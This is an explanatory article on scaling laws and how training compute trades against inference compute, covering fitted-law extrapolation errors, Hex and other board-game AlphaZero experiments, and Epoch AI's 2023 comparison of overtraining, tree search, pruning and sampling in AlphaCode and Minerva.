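*y* = *a* + *bx*^(−*c*₀) × [1 + (*x*/*d*)^(1/*f*)]^(−*c*₁*f*),

where *x* is now the quantity that grows, such as compute or data, and not its logarithm. When *x* is far below *d*, the square bracket is close to 1 and the formula is an ordinary power law with exponent *c*₀. When *x* is far above *d*, the exponent is *c*₀ + *c*₁. The constant *f* sets how gradual the change is. Each further break adds another bracket and three more constants.

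On a public benchmark of scaling data, this formula gave the most accurate extrapolations for 69% of image-classification tasks and 75% of language tasks, compared with 14% and 10% for the best of the four rival formulas. But its accuracy depends on having data from around the break. If a sharp break lies beyond the largest run, the data contain almost no information about it. Caballero and colleagues trained small models to add four-digit numbers, averaging more than 1,000 runs at each dataset size. Performance began to improve much faster at around 415 training examples, and the formula could predict the rest of the curve only when the fit included runs with at least 720 examples.

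A smoother version appears in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026), which compares optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training. It uses models with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters and fits the law *L* = *a* + *bC*^−*c* + *eC*^−*f*, in which the term with the larger exponent matters most at low compute and the other takes over later. Suppose the exponents are 0.2 and 0.05 and the two terms are equal at the centre of the data. Over a 2-OOM range around that centre, the excess loss (*L* − *a*) stays within 0.8% of a straight line on logarithmic axes, while the local exponent falls from 0.14 to 0.11. At 5 OOM above the centre, the local exponent is 0.07.

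Ferbach and colleagues report that optimizers with similar results on small models can behave very differently on large ones. As the models grew, some optimizers lost part of their advantage over the usual one, while the best version of the team's own method increased its advantage, saving up to 40% of the compute. The team also assumed that every optimizer has the same floor *a*. The assumption is reasonable because the models all learned from the same text, but the long-run comparison depends on it.

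### What happened when researchers extrapolated

Perhaps the best-known error of this kind concerns how to divide a growing budget between parameters and data. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best number of parameters grows as training compute to the power 0.73, while the Chinchilla paper put the power at 0.50. If the budget grows 10,000 times larger, the best number of parameters grows about 830 times larger under the first rule and 100 times larger under the second. Under the Chinchilla law this power equals β/(α + β), so an error in it also means an error in the ratio of the exponents α and β, which sets the exchange rate for overtraining.

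Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced much of the disagreement to the earlier study's using small models and not counting embedding parameters, which store a representation of each token. When they simulated the Chinchilla study under those conditions, they got a power close to 0.73. Leaving out these parameters matters far more for small models. In the models that Ferbach and colleagues trained, embedding and output tables make up 48% of the parameters in a model with 186 million and 10% in one with 2.6 billion.

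In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the Kaplan result on two datasets and then corrected three things: the compute used by the network's last layer, the length of the warm-up at the start of training, and optimizer settings that should have varied with model size. With those corrections, their results agreed closely with the Chinchilla law.

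An error that changes steadily with model size changes the slope of the fitted line without adding scatter around it. The standard error therefore doesn't include this error, and extra runs don't reduce it.

Xiao (2024), in *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning*, tested extrapolation with two training recipes, one of them modified in ways that had improved results on small models. For each recipe he fitted a power law with a floor to five runs of up to 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and then trained larger models. The modified recipe departed from its predicted curve at around 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than ten times the compute of the largest fitted run, and the other did so at about 10²¹, less than 30 times. The fits also predicted that the modified recipe would lose its lead between 4 and 5 × 10²¹ FLOP. It lost it between 2 and 3 × 10²⁰, less than a tenth of the predicted compute. Estimating the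 exchange rate is similar to predicting where these curves cross, since both depend on finding where two systems perform equally well.

Some of these failures may come from poor tuning. Lourie and colleagues trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters with many combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and used the best results to predict the performance of a model with 268 million. With 4 or 16 combinations per model size, no scaling law was visible. With 64, a law appeared but predicted poorly, and with 256 it predicted well. Small models are harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Lourie and colleagues also found that how researchers count parameters, which Pearce and Song emphasize, mattered little compared with tuning.

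Testing the same few settings at every model size could easily distort the exchange rate between training and inference compute, because small models would fall further short of their potential than large ones. Training compute would then look more valuable than it is, and the estimated rate would be too high. This distortion shrinks as models grow, so a constant rate would appear to fall.

Even careful tuning didn't make long forecasts reliable. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to several independent samples of 128 runs. The fitted curves were similar near the data but diverged farther out, because the estimated floors varied widely. In a comparison of two designs for the transformer, the network behind most language models, the long-run forecast depended on the assumption about the floor. The design that did worse in the experiments would eventually overtake the other if each had its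 own floor, but not if they shared one.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much the forecasts of equally good fits can differ. Software usually searches for the best-fitting constants from many starting points and reports a single answer. Their method instead divides the whole space of possible constants into boxes. After a change of variables, raising any constant can only raise the predicted losses, so the predictions at a box's two extreme corners bound every prediction inside it. If even those bounds are too far from the data, the method discards the box. Otherwise it splits the box and tests each part the same way. The remaining boxes give guaranteed limits on the forecasts of every nearly optimal fit within the range searched.

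In a synthetic example, two curves with fitting errors within 1% of the minimum were extrapolated to 300 times the range of the data, where their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6. Mlodozeniec and Frei then fitted the five-constant Chinchilla law to four real sets of training runs. Among curves that fitted at least as well as the standard procedure's answer, compute estimates differed by up to a factor of 14 in one set and 146 in another, with the other sets in between. Guaranteed limits would have taken too much computation for five constants, so they found these extremes by ordinary search, and the true ranges are at least as wide. But part of the spread arises because the standard procedure missed the best fit, with errors 2% to 180% above the minimum. The ranges also include every curve that fits well enough, however implausible its constants,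 so they don't show how probable each estimate is.

### Why loss is easier to forecast than an exchange rate

People who rely on scaling laws can fairly reply that the forecasts have often been right. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a page describing one of a family of language models, reports a forecast that the developers registered before training their largest model, which used 10²³ FLOP. They made the forecast using 300 times less compute, and it came within 0.2% of the model's final loss. Xiao notes that OpenAI reported accurate extrapolations over factors of 1,000 and 10,000 for GPT-4, though it remains unclear which techniques made this possible. The Farseer law and the coupled law of Videau and colleagues also predicted losses to within 1% outside the range of data they were fitted to. So extrapolating over a factor of ten in compute is often manageable, and extrapolating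 over a factor of several hundred is possible.

Developers whose extrapolations succeed tend to follow one recipe and adjust its settings sensibly as the models grow. They also tend to forecast loss, which changes smoothly, on the same kind of text, and to check the curve on larger runs before relying on it. The examples above show that a good fit doesn't guarantee success, not that extrapolation must fail. The Delphi runs are one of the four sets in which Mlodozeniec and Frei found well-fitting curves that disagreed by a factor of at least 14.

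The exchange rate is harder to forecast than loss, partly because it compares amounts of compute at equal performance, and loss curves are nearly flat at high compute. Under the first of the two laws with different floors, at five orders of magnitude above the centre, a 1% error in loss corresponds to a factor of two in compute. An excellent loss forecast can therefore give a poor estimate of how much compute one system needs to match another.

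The exchange rate between training and inference compute also stays constant only if the returns to both continue and any changes in those returns are proportional. A predictable loss curve doesn't guarantee this. The formula of Caballero and colleagues can describe a break in either return, but it handles one input at a time, so it can't describe how the return to inference depends on training.

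The most serious difficulty is that developers usually increase both inputs together. In the Delphi family, the large runs reserved for testing used the mix of parameters and data that the developers considered best for each budget. If parameters and data grow at equal rates, each OOM of training compute comes with half an OOM of inference compute per token. Along that path, a model with *b*₁ = 1.0 and *b*₂ = 0.7 predicts a gain of 1.0 + 0.35 = 1.35 points per OOM of training compute. A model with *b*₁ = 0.5 and *b*₂ = 1.7 predicts the same gain. A forecaster could predict every large run on that path perfectly without knowing which model is right, although the two models' exchange rates are 1.43 and 0.29.

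## Board-game experiments

In a board game, researchers can vary training and inference compute separately, which developers of language models rarely do. They can stop an agent's training at any point and then let it look ahead by different amounts before each move. The agents also need so little compute that experiments can cover everything from random to perfect play. The best-known measurement of the exchange rate between training and inference compute comes from the game of Hex, where the rate looked constant. A second analysis of closely related data found that the rate changes.

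### Hex, from random to perfect play

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped grid, and the first to connect their two sides wins. Jones trained agents with AlphaZero, DeepMind's algorithm in which a neural network learns a game by playing against itself. The agents choose moves with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations, using the network to suggest moves and estimate who is ahead. The search returns most often to the moves that have looked best so far, and when the agent picks its move, it favours those it has explored most. Each position added to the tree, called a node, takes one run of the network, so the inference compute for a move is the number of nodes times the compute for one run.

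The roughly 200 networks ranged from one layer of one neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, and the boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The training limit was 10¹² FLOP on the smallest board and 10¹⁷ on the largest. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of the agents during training and played them against each other to calculate Elo ratings. A player rated 400 points above another has ten-to-one odds of winning. Jones set perfect play at zero by testing the best agents against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. An agent at −500 wins about one game in 19 against a perfect player.

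Ten times more training compute added about 510 Elo when the search was fixed at 64 nodes. In Jones's fitted formula, agents on the 9×9 board go from random play, at about −1,860 Elo, to perfect play as training compute grows by 3.6 orders of magnitude. The 510-point gain comes partly from extra inference compute, because the best network size grows with the training budget and larger networks use more compute per move.

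Jones measured the trade by varying the search of agents trained for the 9×9 board from 1 to 512 nodes, a range of 2.7 OOM. The equal-performance curves were roughly straight. Ten times more training replaced about 15 times more search, a rate of 1.2 OOM of search per OOM of training. This held down to a single node, where the agent doesn't look ahead at all. Jones had expected test-time compute to be much less valuable than training compute, and suggests that they trade so evenly because search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all of them.

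This was a small addition to the study, and Jones gives no margin of error for the factor of 15. The main result was that training curves from small boards predicted those on larger boards. It concerned training compute with a fixed search, so it doesn't show that the exchange rate stays the same across board sizes.

### The trade near perfect play

Villalobos and Atkinson replicated and extended the experiment. They fitted the formula

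Elo = *E* + σ₁(log *C*) + σ₂(log *M*),

where *C* is training compute, *M* is the number of search nodes, and σ₁ and σ₂ are S-curves that start flat, rise and level off. They fitted it only to agents trained under one rule for how network size and training length grow together, to isolate the effect of adding nodes.

For weak agents, the rate and span of the trade were stable, and a little over 1.6 orders of magnitude (OOM) of inference replaced 1 OOM of training. For strong agents, the rate almost reversed, with 1.1 OOM of inference replacing 1.6 OOM of training, or about 0.7 OOM of inference per OOM of training. At perfect play there was no trade, because a single combination used the least of both kinds of compute. Villalobos and Atkinson attribute the change to a limit on what larger networks can do by themselves, since agents beyond about −500 Elo needed more search to improve.

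In the formula, the exchange rate is the ratio of the two slopes, so it stays constant while both curves rise steadily. When the training curve starts to flatten first, further training adds little, so a small amount of search can replace a lot of training and the rate falls.

The span shrinks for a different reason, which a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an untrained agent without search has an Elo rating of −2,000. Each order of magnitude (OOM) of training compute adds 500 Elo, up to a limit of 1,500. Search adds 500 Elo in total, spread evenly over 1.6 OOM of inference compute.

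| Target Elo | Training with the least possible search | Training with full search | Trade available |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 2 OOM | 1 OOM | 1 OOM of training for 1.6 of search |
| −500 | 3 OOM | 2 OOM | 1 OOM of training for 1.6 of search |
| −250 | 3 OOM | 2.5 OOM | 0.5 OOM of training for 0.8 of search |
| 0 | 3 OOM | 3 OOM | none |

An agent can reach any target up to −500 without search. Above that, more training no longer helps, so the agent needs some search, and less of the search can be traded for training. Perfect play requires the maximum amount of both.

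### Why similar data gave two answers

Jones summarised the whole 9×9 experiment with one rate, 1.2. Villalobos and Atkinson reported different rates for weak and strong agents, 1.6 and 0.7. Jones's rate lies between these and may be an average. At a rate of 1.6, replacing ten times more training takes 40 times more search, compared with 15 times at Jones's rate.

The two analyses also used different sets of agents. Jones's curves show the least compute needed to reach each rating, so network size can vary freely along a curve, which a fixed rule for network size would prevent. Villalobos and Atkinson found that combining the trade from changing network size with the trade from changing search gave a total span close to the sum of the two.

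The choice of formula matters most near the highest rating. Adding two S-curves that each level off guarantees that the trade vanishes there. Suppose instead that, in the invented example, training and search had no separate limits and only their total was capped at zero. Both formulas would give the same ratings for every agent with up to 3 OOM of training and 1.6 OOM of search, so an experiment confined to that range couldn't distinguish them. But under the second formula, 4 OOM of training would give perfect play without any search, and the trade would continue at a constant rate up to the highest rating.

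Agents didn't get past −500 Elo without more search, which is evidence for separate limits, but training runs that were too short could also explain this. By Jones's fit, perfect play on the 9×9 board takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP of training with a 64-node search. At Jones's constant rate, a network of the same size would need about 34 times more training to play perfectly with a single node, and the largest runs had only about six times more. Agents without search would therefore fall short of perfect play even if the rate were constant. The training curve that Villalobos and Atkinson fitted does level off, which suggests a real limit, though only for the one training rule they used.

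Even if the change near the top is real, scale may not be the cause. On a single board, the agents with the most training are also the closest to perfect play, so the effect of scale can't be separated from the effect of the ceiling. Larger boards could separate them, because the training compute needed for perfect play rose sevenfold with each step in board size, or about 5 orders of magnitude between 3×3 and 9×9. Measuring the rate at −500 Elo, a fixed distance from perfect play, on every board would show whether it changes with training compute, although a larger board is also a different task.

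The Hex experiments give reasonable support for a constant rate of trade between training and inference compute among agents well below perfect play. With a 64-node search, the range from random play to −500 Elo spans about 2.7 orders of magnitude of training compute. Extending the rate further requires assuming that it stays constant at greater scale and that performance is still far from its ceiling.

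### Other games, other slopes

In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to line up five pieces and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. They varied network width from 4 to 256 neurons and repeated each training run six times. They measured playing strength by γ, where Elo = 400 log₁₀ γ, so if Elo rises by a constant amount with each tenfold increase in compute, γ grows as a power of compute.

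In Connect Four and Pentago, playing strength grew as training compute to the power 0.55 until the agents approached perfect play. The power for Jones's Hex agents, which used the same basic algorithm, was about 1.3. Ten times more training compute therefore added 220 Elo in Connect Four and Pentago and more than twice that in Hex. Neumann and Gros couldn't say whether the games or the network designs caused the gap. If search were equally valuable in all three games, the exchange rate between training and inference compute in Connect Four would be less than half the rate in Hex. That is only a rough guide, because the best network size in Connect Four grew as training compute to the power 0.62, so ten times more training compute also brought about four times more compute per move.

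In an appendix, Neumann and Gros gave fully trained Connect Four agents the same compute per move, which let the smallest networks search up to 100 times more positions than the largest. Bigger networks still played better, but only up to a certain size, after which the trend broke down. That size was larger when the agents had more compute per move. Inference compute can therefore go toward a bigger network or a longer search, and the best split depends on how much is available. A trade rate measured only by adding search nodes may miss part of what inference compute can do at larger scales. This experiment can't provide the rate itself, because the agents were all fully trained.

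Neumann and Gros also applied their law for the best network size to AlphaZero and its predecessor AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind had trained for chess, shogi and Go. Both used much smaller networks than the law predicts. If the law applied to them, networks up to 100 times larger would have played better for the same training compute. The law may not apply, since those games are much larger and the networks had a different design. Or the networks may really have been too small for their training, which would fit the long, nearly flat tails of DeepMind's training curves. A smaller network also has an advantage when an agent must move quickly. The mismatch therefore doesn't show whether the law failed to extrapolate or the design favoured low inference compute.

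### When larger networks play worse

Performance can also rise and then fall as networks grow, for reasons unrelated to a ceiling. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) studied agents that play checkers and Oware, a game of capturing seeds. As the networks grew, the agents' ratings rose steadily and then fell. A researcher who had tested only the smaller networks would have predicted continued improvement.

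The explanation starts with how often each position occurs. In Connect Four and Pentago, a position's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, a pattern known as Zipf's law. This pattern arises mainly because games branch from a shared opening, so early positions recur often and late ones rarely. Agents learned the most frequent positions best, even though these were the hardest to solve. In Oware and checkers, play empties the board and many games converge on the same few endings, so some late positions are also very common. The largest Oware networks predicted these endings better than smaller networks, but lost some of what they had learned about openings.

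This was a poor exchange because search can solve most endings with little help from a network. The extra capacity went to positions where inference could already substitute well for training. In that range, enlarging the network further made play worse, so matching the larger network took no extra search.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Leaving late positions out of the training data didn't solve the problem, and agents with different training settings reached higher ratings in Oware, so the fall is partly due to the training settings. In their earlier paper, Neumann and Gros suspected that the cause was how Oware positions were fed to the network.

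The later study also found that how much a larger network improves play depends on how the agents choose moves after training. In Connect Four, changing the randomness of those choices at inference changed how often different positions came up and the exponent relating playing strength to network size. Every agent still searched 300 nodes per move, so the experiment doesn't measure the trade between network size and search.

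### Search curves for individual agents

Several studies measure how search helps trained agents. Caballero and colleagues fitted their broken power law to the Elo of one of Jones's agents, a network with two layers of 128 neurons, at smaller search sizes and accurately predicted its Elo at larger ones. This is evidence that Elo changes smoothly with inference compute for that network, but a result from one network can't show whether the relationship changes with training.

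The same limit applies to *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, a 2026 paper on training with little compute. It compares the strength of its final network, which has 6.32 million parameters, at different search budgets. Training took 2.5 days and about $43 of rented computing, so it would be affordable to repeat the comparison on snapshots from different stages of training. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests two training methods on 9×9 Go with 0 to 800 simulated lines of play per move. Agents trained with its new method, KLENT, grew stronger with more search, as AlphaZero agents do. Search therefore helps under more than one training method, but this comparison does not vary the amount of training.

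### From games to language models

Games are attractive for this research because a small experiment can cover every level of skill, and performance has an exact upper limit. Jones's project took about 500 GPU-hours of training and 100 of evaluation. Any comparable experiment on large language models would take far more compute.

But the Hex networks are tiny. Jones found that one with about 500,000 parameters could reach perfect play on the 9×9 board. Running it once takes about 500,000 FLOP, compared with 2 billion for the network in ELF OpenGo, an open program for full-size Go. Progress is also not always as smooth as in Hex. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note that AlphaGo Zero sometimes improved greatly after a little more training and then reached a plateau.

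Training compute and inference compute are unusually similar in self-play. AlphaZero's training consists mostly of search, and the network learns to reproduce the results. In the Connect Four and Pentago experiments, the network ran about 2,000 times to generate games for each backward pass that updated it. This makes it less surprising that search after training can replace training, but pre-training a language model on existing text involves no search.

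A game program also has a perfect simulator, which computes the exact position after each move and identifies a win with certainty, so a longer search rests on reliable information. A language model working on an open question has to evaluate its own intermediate steps and may do so incorrectly. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) cites the straight-line trade-off in board games when it proposes that reasoning in language models follows a similar law. It acknowledges that the evidence for language models is limited because the necessary training is expensive.

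## Epoch AI's 2023 comparison of five techniques

Hex was one of five cases in the report that Villalobos and Atkinson published in July 2023. For each technique, they asked how much compute can be traded between training and inference, and whether that amount changes with scale. Their rule of thumb is that a technique can reduce either training or inference compute by about one order of magnitude if the other increases by somewhat more than one.

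Epoch AI also estimated the trade for different kinds of task, starting from models like GPT-4. For most language tasks, they expected 1 to 2 OOM of extra inference compute to save about 1 OOM of training compute. For tasks that involve a sequence of steps or split into easier parts, they expected 2 to 3 OOM to save about 2. For tasks where answers are easy to check and failed attempts don't matter much, such as formal proofs, they expected 5 to 6 OOM to save 3 to 4.

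### From published results to spans

Each technique has one setting that moves compute between training and inference, such as the number of samples or the share of a network's weights that developers keep. Villalobos and Atkinson took results at many settings, mostly from other people's papers, and fitted a formula for performance as a function of both kinds of compute. They then drew the formula's equal-performance curves and measured the stretch of each where the marginal rate is better than 6 to 1.

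The first four columns below follow their summary table. The last column gives the basis for each entry on scale.

| Technique | Largest span, training (OOM) | Largest span, inference (OOM) | Effect of greater scale | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | 1.2 | 0.7 | None | The Chinchilla formula, which allows no other answer |
| Tree search (Hex) | 1.6 | 1.6 | Span suddenly approaches 0 near perfect play | Measurements on one board, plus a fitted curve |
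| Pruning | about 1 | about 1 | Span grows slightly, returns to training grow | Measurements on image classifiers |
| Sampling, cheap checking | 3 | 6 | Span grows | Extrapolation from five models |
| Sampling, costly checking | 1 | 1.45 | None | A curve fitted to the same five models |
| Chain of thought | no estimate | no estimate | Unknown | Too little data |

Chain of thought, where a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, has no span because people usually either used it or didn't, so there was no range of settings to fit.

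Dividing one column by the other doesn't always give the rate at which training and inference compute trade off, because the two maxima can come from different curves. In the Hex row, the inference figure comes from weak agents and the training figure from strong ones, so together they don't show a one-for-one trade, although they appear to.

### Code generation with ten submissions

The sampling figures come from AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that writes programs for coding competitions. It generates up to a million programs for each problem, discards the about 99% that fail the example tests in the problem statement, and submits at most ten of the rest. The score, 10@k, is the percentage of problems that AlphaCode solves with at least one of ten programs chosen from *k* samples. Villalobos and Atkinson used it to represent tasks where checking an answer takes a lot of resources.

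Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, trained five models with 284 million to 41.1 billion parameters. The smallest was trained on 354 billion tokens and the largest on 967 billion. Training took from 6.0 × 10²⁰ to 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6*ND* approximation, a range of 2.6 OOM. The approximation is rough here because each token passes through only part of the network. The researchers compared the models on 117 problems.

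Villalobos and Atkinson fitted an S-curve to these results, with the logarithm of inference compute as the input. The curve is steeper for models with more training, and it levels off below 100%. On the fitted curves, 1.45 orders of magnitude of inference compute replace one order of magnitude of training compute, apparently at every scale. Villalobos and Atkinson had "low confidence in this conclusion" because the data cover few orders of magnitude.

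The published solve rates support that caution. Here are the 10@k scores of three of the models:

| Parameters | Training FLOP | 1,000 samples | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 3.9 × 10²¹ | 12.4% | 17.3% | 21.5% | 24.2% |
| 8.7 billion | 6.5 × 10²² | 16.9% | 22.6% | 27.1% | 30.1% |
| 41.1 billion | 2.4 × 10²³ | 16.9% | 23.9% | 28.2% | 31.8% |

The 8.7-billion-parameter model solves 22.6% of the problems with 10,000 samples. By interpolation, the 1.1-billion-parameter model needs about 26 times as many samples to match it, but each sample takes about an eighth of the compute. So about 3.2 times as much inference compute replaces a 17-fold increase in training compute, a rate of 0.4. The same calculation gives a rate of almost zero at a score of 16.9% and 0.6 at 24.2%. These rates are below 1.45 at least partly because the reported span continues to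 the point where the marginal rate reaches 6. The rate's rise with the target score doesn't show that the trade changes with scale, because two fixed models would sit on a steeper part of the curve at a higher target even if all the equal-performance curves had the same bent shape.

The two larger models show no trade between training and inference compute, because the smaller of them uses less of both. At scores of 23.9% and 28.2%, the 8.7-billion-parameter model needs less than half the inference compute of the 41.1-billion-parameter model, and it took about a quarter of the training compute. Li, Choi and colleagues had stopped training the largest model early for lack of resources, so it was undertrained compared with the others. The gaps in score are also only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points, or between one and two problems out of 117. The top half order of magnitude of the training range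 therefore provides very little evidence about the exchange rate.

The size of the span also depends on a plateau that nobody observed. The largest model was still improving between 100,000 and a million samples, and Li, Choi and colleagues say only that the 10@k curves bend down slightly. The 1.45 depends on the point where more samples stop being worth drawing, and that point comes mainly from the fitted curve.

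A better way of choosing the ten programs would move that point. Li, Choi and colleagues also tried clustering, which groups programs that give the same outputs on extra inputs and submits one from each of the largest groups. Clustering raised the 1.1-billion-parameter model's score from 24.2% to 28.4% at a million samples but made almost no difference at a thousand, so a span measured for one selection method may not apply to another.

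### Code generation with unlimited submissions

If AlphaCode can submit every sample, the score becomes pass@k, and the reported trade is much larger. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that at small scales, 3 to 4 orders of magnitude (OOM) of inference compute could replace up to 2 OOM of training compute. Close to perfect accuracy, 6 OOM of inference would replace 4 OOM of training, although their summary table gives 3. They estimated that each extra OOM of training compute adds 0.75 OOM to the span of the trade in both training and inference compute.

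Much of this growth is built into the formula. As before, *t* and *i* are the logarithms of training and inference compute, and *y* is the score. Between the point *i* = *x*₀, where the score starts to rise, and the point where it reaches 100%, the formula is approximately

*y* = *b*(*i* − *x*₀), with *b* = *c* + *a* × *t*.

With *y* fixed, this is a hyperbola, and the exchange rate along it is *ay*/*b*². The rate falls from 6 to 1/6 as *b* rises from √(*ay*/6) to √(6*ay*). The span is therefore about 2.04√(*y*/*a*) OOM in both training and inference compute. Quadrupling the score doubles the span, whatever the constants are, as long as *a* is positive and we ignore the minimum of one sample.

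The data support a positive *a*, because Li, Choi and colleagues found that larger models gained more from each tenfold increase in samples. But the formula assumes that every model, however small, would solve every problem given enough samples. If small models' performance has a ceiling, no amount of sampling can replace the training needed to exceed it, and the span can't keep growing.

The AlphaCode models solved only around a third of the problems, so scores near 100% are far outside the data. Villalobos and Atkinson note that they extrapolated over twice the range of the fit, and they advise against taking the fitted model very seriously.

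The checks also accepted some faulty programs. Li, Choi and colleagues inspected one accepted program for each of 50 problems that a 1-billion-parameter model had solved. They found that 4% were wrong, and 46% were either wrong or too slow for the problem's time limit. Drawing more samples gives a model more chances to produce a faulty program that passes, so pass@k probably overstates how much training compute can be replaced with inference compute.

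### The plateau in mathematics

The results were different for Minerva, a family of Google language models with extra training on mathematical text. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) tested models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters on MATH, a set of school competition problems. They drew 256 answers per problem from each of the two smaller models and 64 from the largest.

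Villalobos and Atkinson inferred from these results that pass@k levels off after a certain number of samples. They thought AlphaCode's performance would probably level off too with enough samples. Their formula for unlimited submissions would then be invalid, and the formula for ten submissions would apply instead.

Lewkowycz and colleagues read their own curves differently. They found that majority voting, which picks the most common answer, levelled off quickly and reached 97% of its final accuracy by 64 samples, while pass@k seemed to keep improving slowly. This makes sense because voting only has to identify the model's most common answer, but pass@k can still benefit from very rare correct ones.

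It is hard to tell who is right from only 256 samples. A single random answer from the 62-billion-parameter model was correct about 22% of the time, and at least one of 256 answers was correct for 84.5% of problems. If the failure rate followed a power law through those two points, with no plateau, the first tenfold increase in samples would add 38 percentage points to the share of problems solved, the second 20 and the third 10. On an ordinary graph, that would look a lot like levelling off.

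The 84.5% also includes some problems where the answer was right but the reasoning was wrong. When a problem passed because of a single correct answer that had lost the vote, the reasoning was wrong in an estimated 30% of cases. Lewkowycz and colleagues put the true figure above 68%.

In the voting results, too, a change of recipe can easily be mistaken for an effect of scale. The table compares each smaller model's voted answer with a single answer from the next larger model. The tests other than MATH cover university science courses (OCWCourses), school word problems (GSM8k) and multiple-choice science questions (MMLU-STEM).

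| Test | 8 billion, voting | 62 billion, single answer | 62 billion, voting | 540 billion, single answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 25.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% | 33.6% |
| OCWCourses | 12.5% | 12.9% | 23.5% | 17.6% |
| GSM8k | 28.4% | 52.4% | 68.5% | 58.8% |
| MMLU-STEM | 43.4% | 53.9% | 63.5% | 63.9% |

With voting, the smallest model never matched a single answer from the middle one, but the middle model beat a single answer from the largest on three tests and nearly matched it on the fourth. Each model is a similar multiple of the size of the one below it (about 7 and 9 times), so extra inference compute seems to help more at larger scale. However, the largest model received only 26 billion tokens of extra training, compared with 109 billion for the middle one and 164 billion for the smallest, and Lewkowycz and colleagues call it highly undertrained. If it had been trained like the other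 two, the middle model might not have caught up.

The largest AlphaCode model, like the largest model in the other family, was relatively undertrained. This is a problem because any test of scale independence depends heavily on the largest model.

### Pruning

Pruning removes weights (parameters) from a trained network so that it takes less compute to run. In the version that Villalobos and Atkinson analysed, developers train the network, delete the 20% of weights closest to zero, reset the others to values from early in training, and train again. They repeat this until the network is small enough. Pruning a fraction *x* of the remaining weights in each of *n* rounds multiplies training compute by (1 − (1 − *x*)ⁿ)/*x*. At 20% per round, getting down to 10% of the weights takes about ten rounds and 4.5 times the training compute, so increasing training compute by about 0.65 OOM reduces inference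 compute by 1 OOM.

The data came from *On the Predictability of Pruning Across Scales* (2020), in which Rosenfeld, Frankle and colleagues pruned networks that classify photographs. Their formula fits the error of 4,301 pruned networks of different widths and depths on one set of images, typically to within about 6%. As pruning proceeds, a network's error stays nearly flat at first, then rises as a power law, and finally levels off at a high value.

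Villalobos and Atkinson found from these data that larger networks could lose more weights before their performance suffered. The span in inference compute grew by only about 0.08 OOM per OOM of training compute. They attributed the growth to overfitting, where a network learns accidental details of its training examples and does worse on new ones. A large, overfitted network would have more weights whose removal improves its performance. They didn't expect the growth to appear on harder tasks or in models that generate text.

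The evidence for overfitting is mixed. Rosenfeld and colleagues left out networks so large that making them bigger raised their error on new images, so their data omits the most obvious overfitting. But light pruning often reduced the error slightly, as we would expect if it removed harmful weights.

Their formula suggests a related explanation. Width, depth and the share of weights kept are interchangeable in the formula, so a wider network can keep a smaller share and have the same error. If the set of training images stays the same, extra width eventually does little to reduce the unpruned network's error, but it still allows developers to remove a larger share of the weights. The span then grows because the data didn't grow with the network. Developers of language models usually increase both together, so under this explanation too, we can learn little about language models from the pruning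 result.

### Constant, shrinking and growing spans

Villalobos and Atkinson sorted the techniques into three types:

- **Constant span.** Performance levels off if only one kind of compute increases, but the amount that can be traded stays the same at every scale. Overtraining is their example.
- **Shrinking span.** Performance levels off in the same way, and the span gets smaller with scale. Their examples are tree search and code generation with limited attempts.
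- **Growing span.** More of either kind of compute always helps, and the span gets larger. Code generation with unlimited attempts is the only plausible case they found.

Code generation with limited attempts is listed here among the techniques whose span shrinks with scale, but the summary table lists no effect of scale for it. Both could be true if the span is constant over the range of the data and shrinks later, near the best possible score. But AlphaCode's 10@k scores never went above about 36%, even when Li, Choi and colleagues pooled samples from their two largest models, so the data include no scores near the best possible.

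Epoch AI expected the span of the trade to stay constant while models are far from perfect performance and to shrink as they approach it. A system near the top score needs almost the maximum of both training and inference compute, as in the board game Hex, so little is left to trade. Epoch AI cites the MATH benchmark as another case.

As with Hex, a large model isn't necessarily close to the ceiling of a test, so the span might never shrink if people keep giving larger models harder problems. The argument also doesn't imply that the span is constant away from the ceiling. The evidence for a constant span there is the weaker Hex agents, the AlphaCode fit in which the authors had low confidence, and the Chinchilla formula, which assumes it.

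### How the rule of thumb spread

Later writers mostly kept the rule but left out its qualifications. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes it in full, then drops the words "somewhat more than" for simplicity and uses a one-for-one exchange. It argues that AI companies should spend similar amounts of compute on training models and on running them for all their users.

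Suppose a company uses a total of *T* compute for training and *I* for inference, and the exchange rate is *r*. Raising training compute by 1% adds 0.01*T* and saves about 0.01*rI* of inference compute. The company can therefore reduce its total by shifting compute between the two until *T* = *rI*. If *r* is 1, the two amounts should be equal. If *r* is 1.45, as in the AlphaCode fit, training should get 59% of the total and inference 41%, so rounding the rate to 1 makes little difference to the argument. The argument also needs the rate to hold only near the company's current allocation, as Epoch AI points out.

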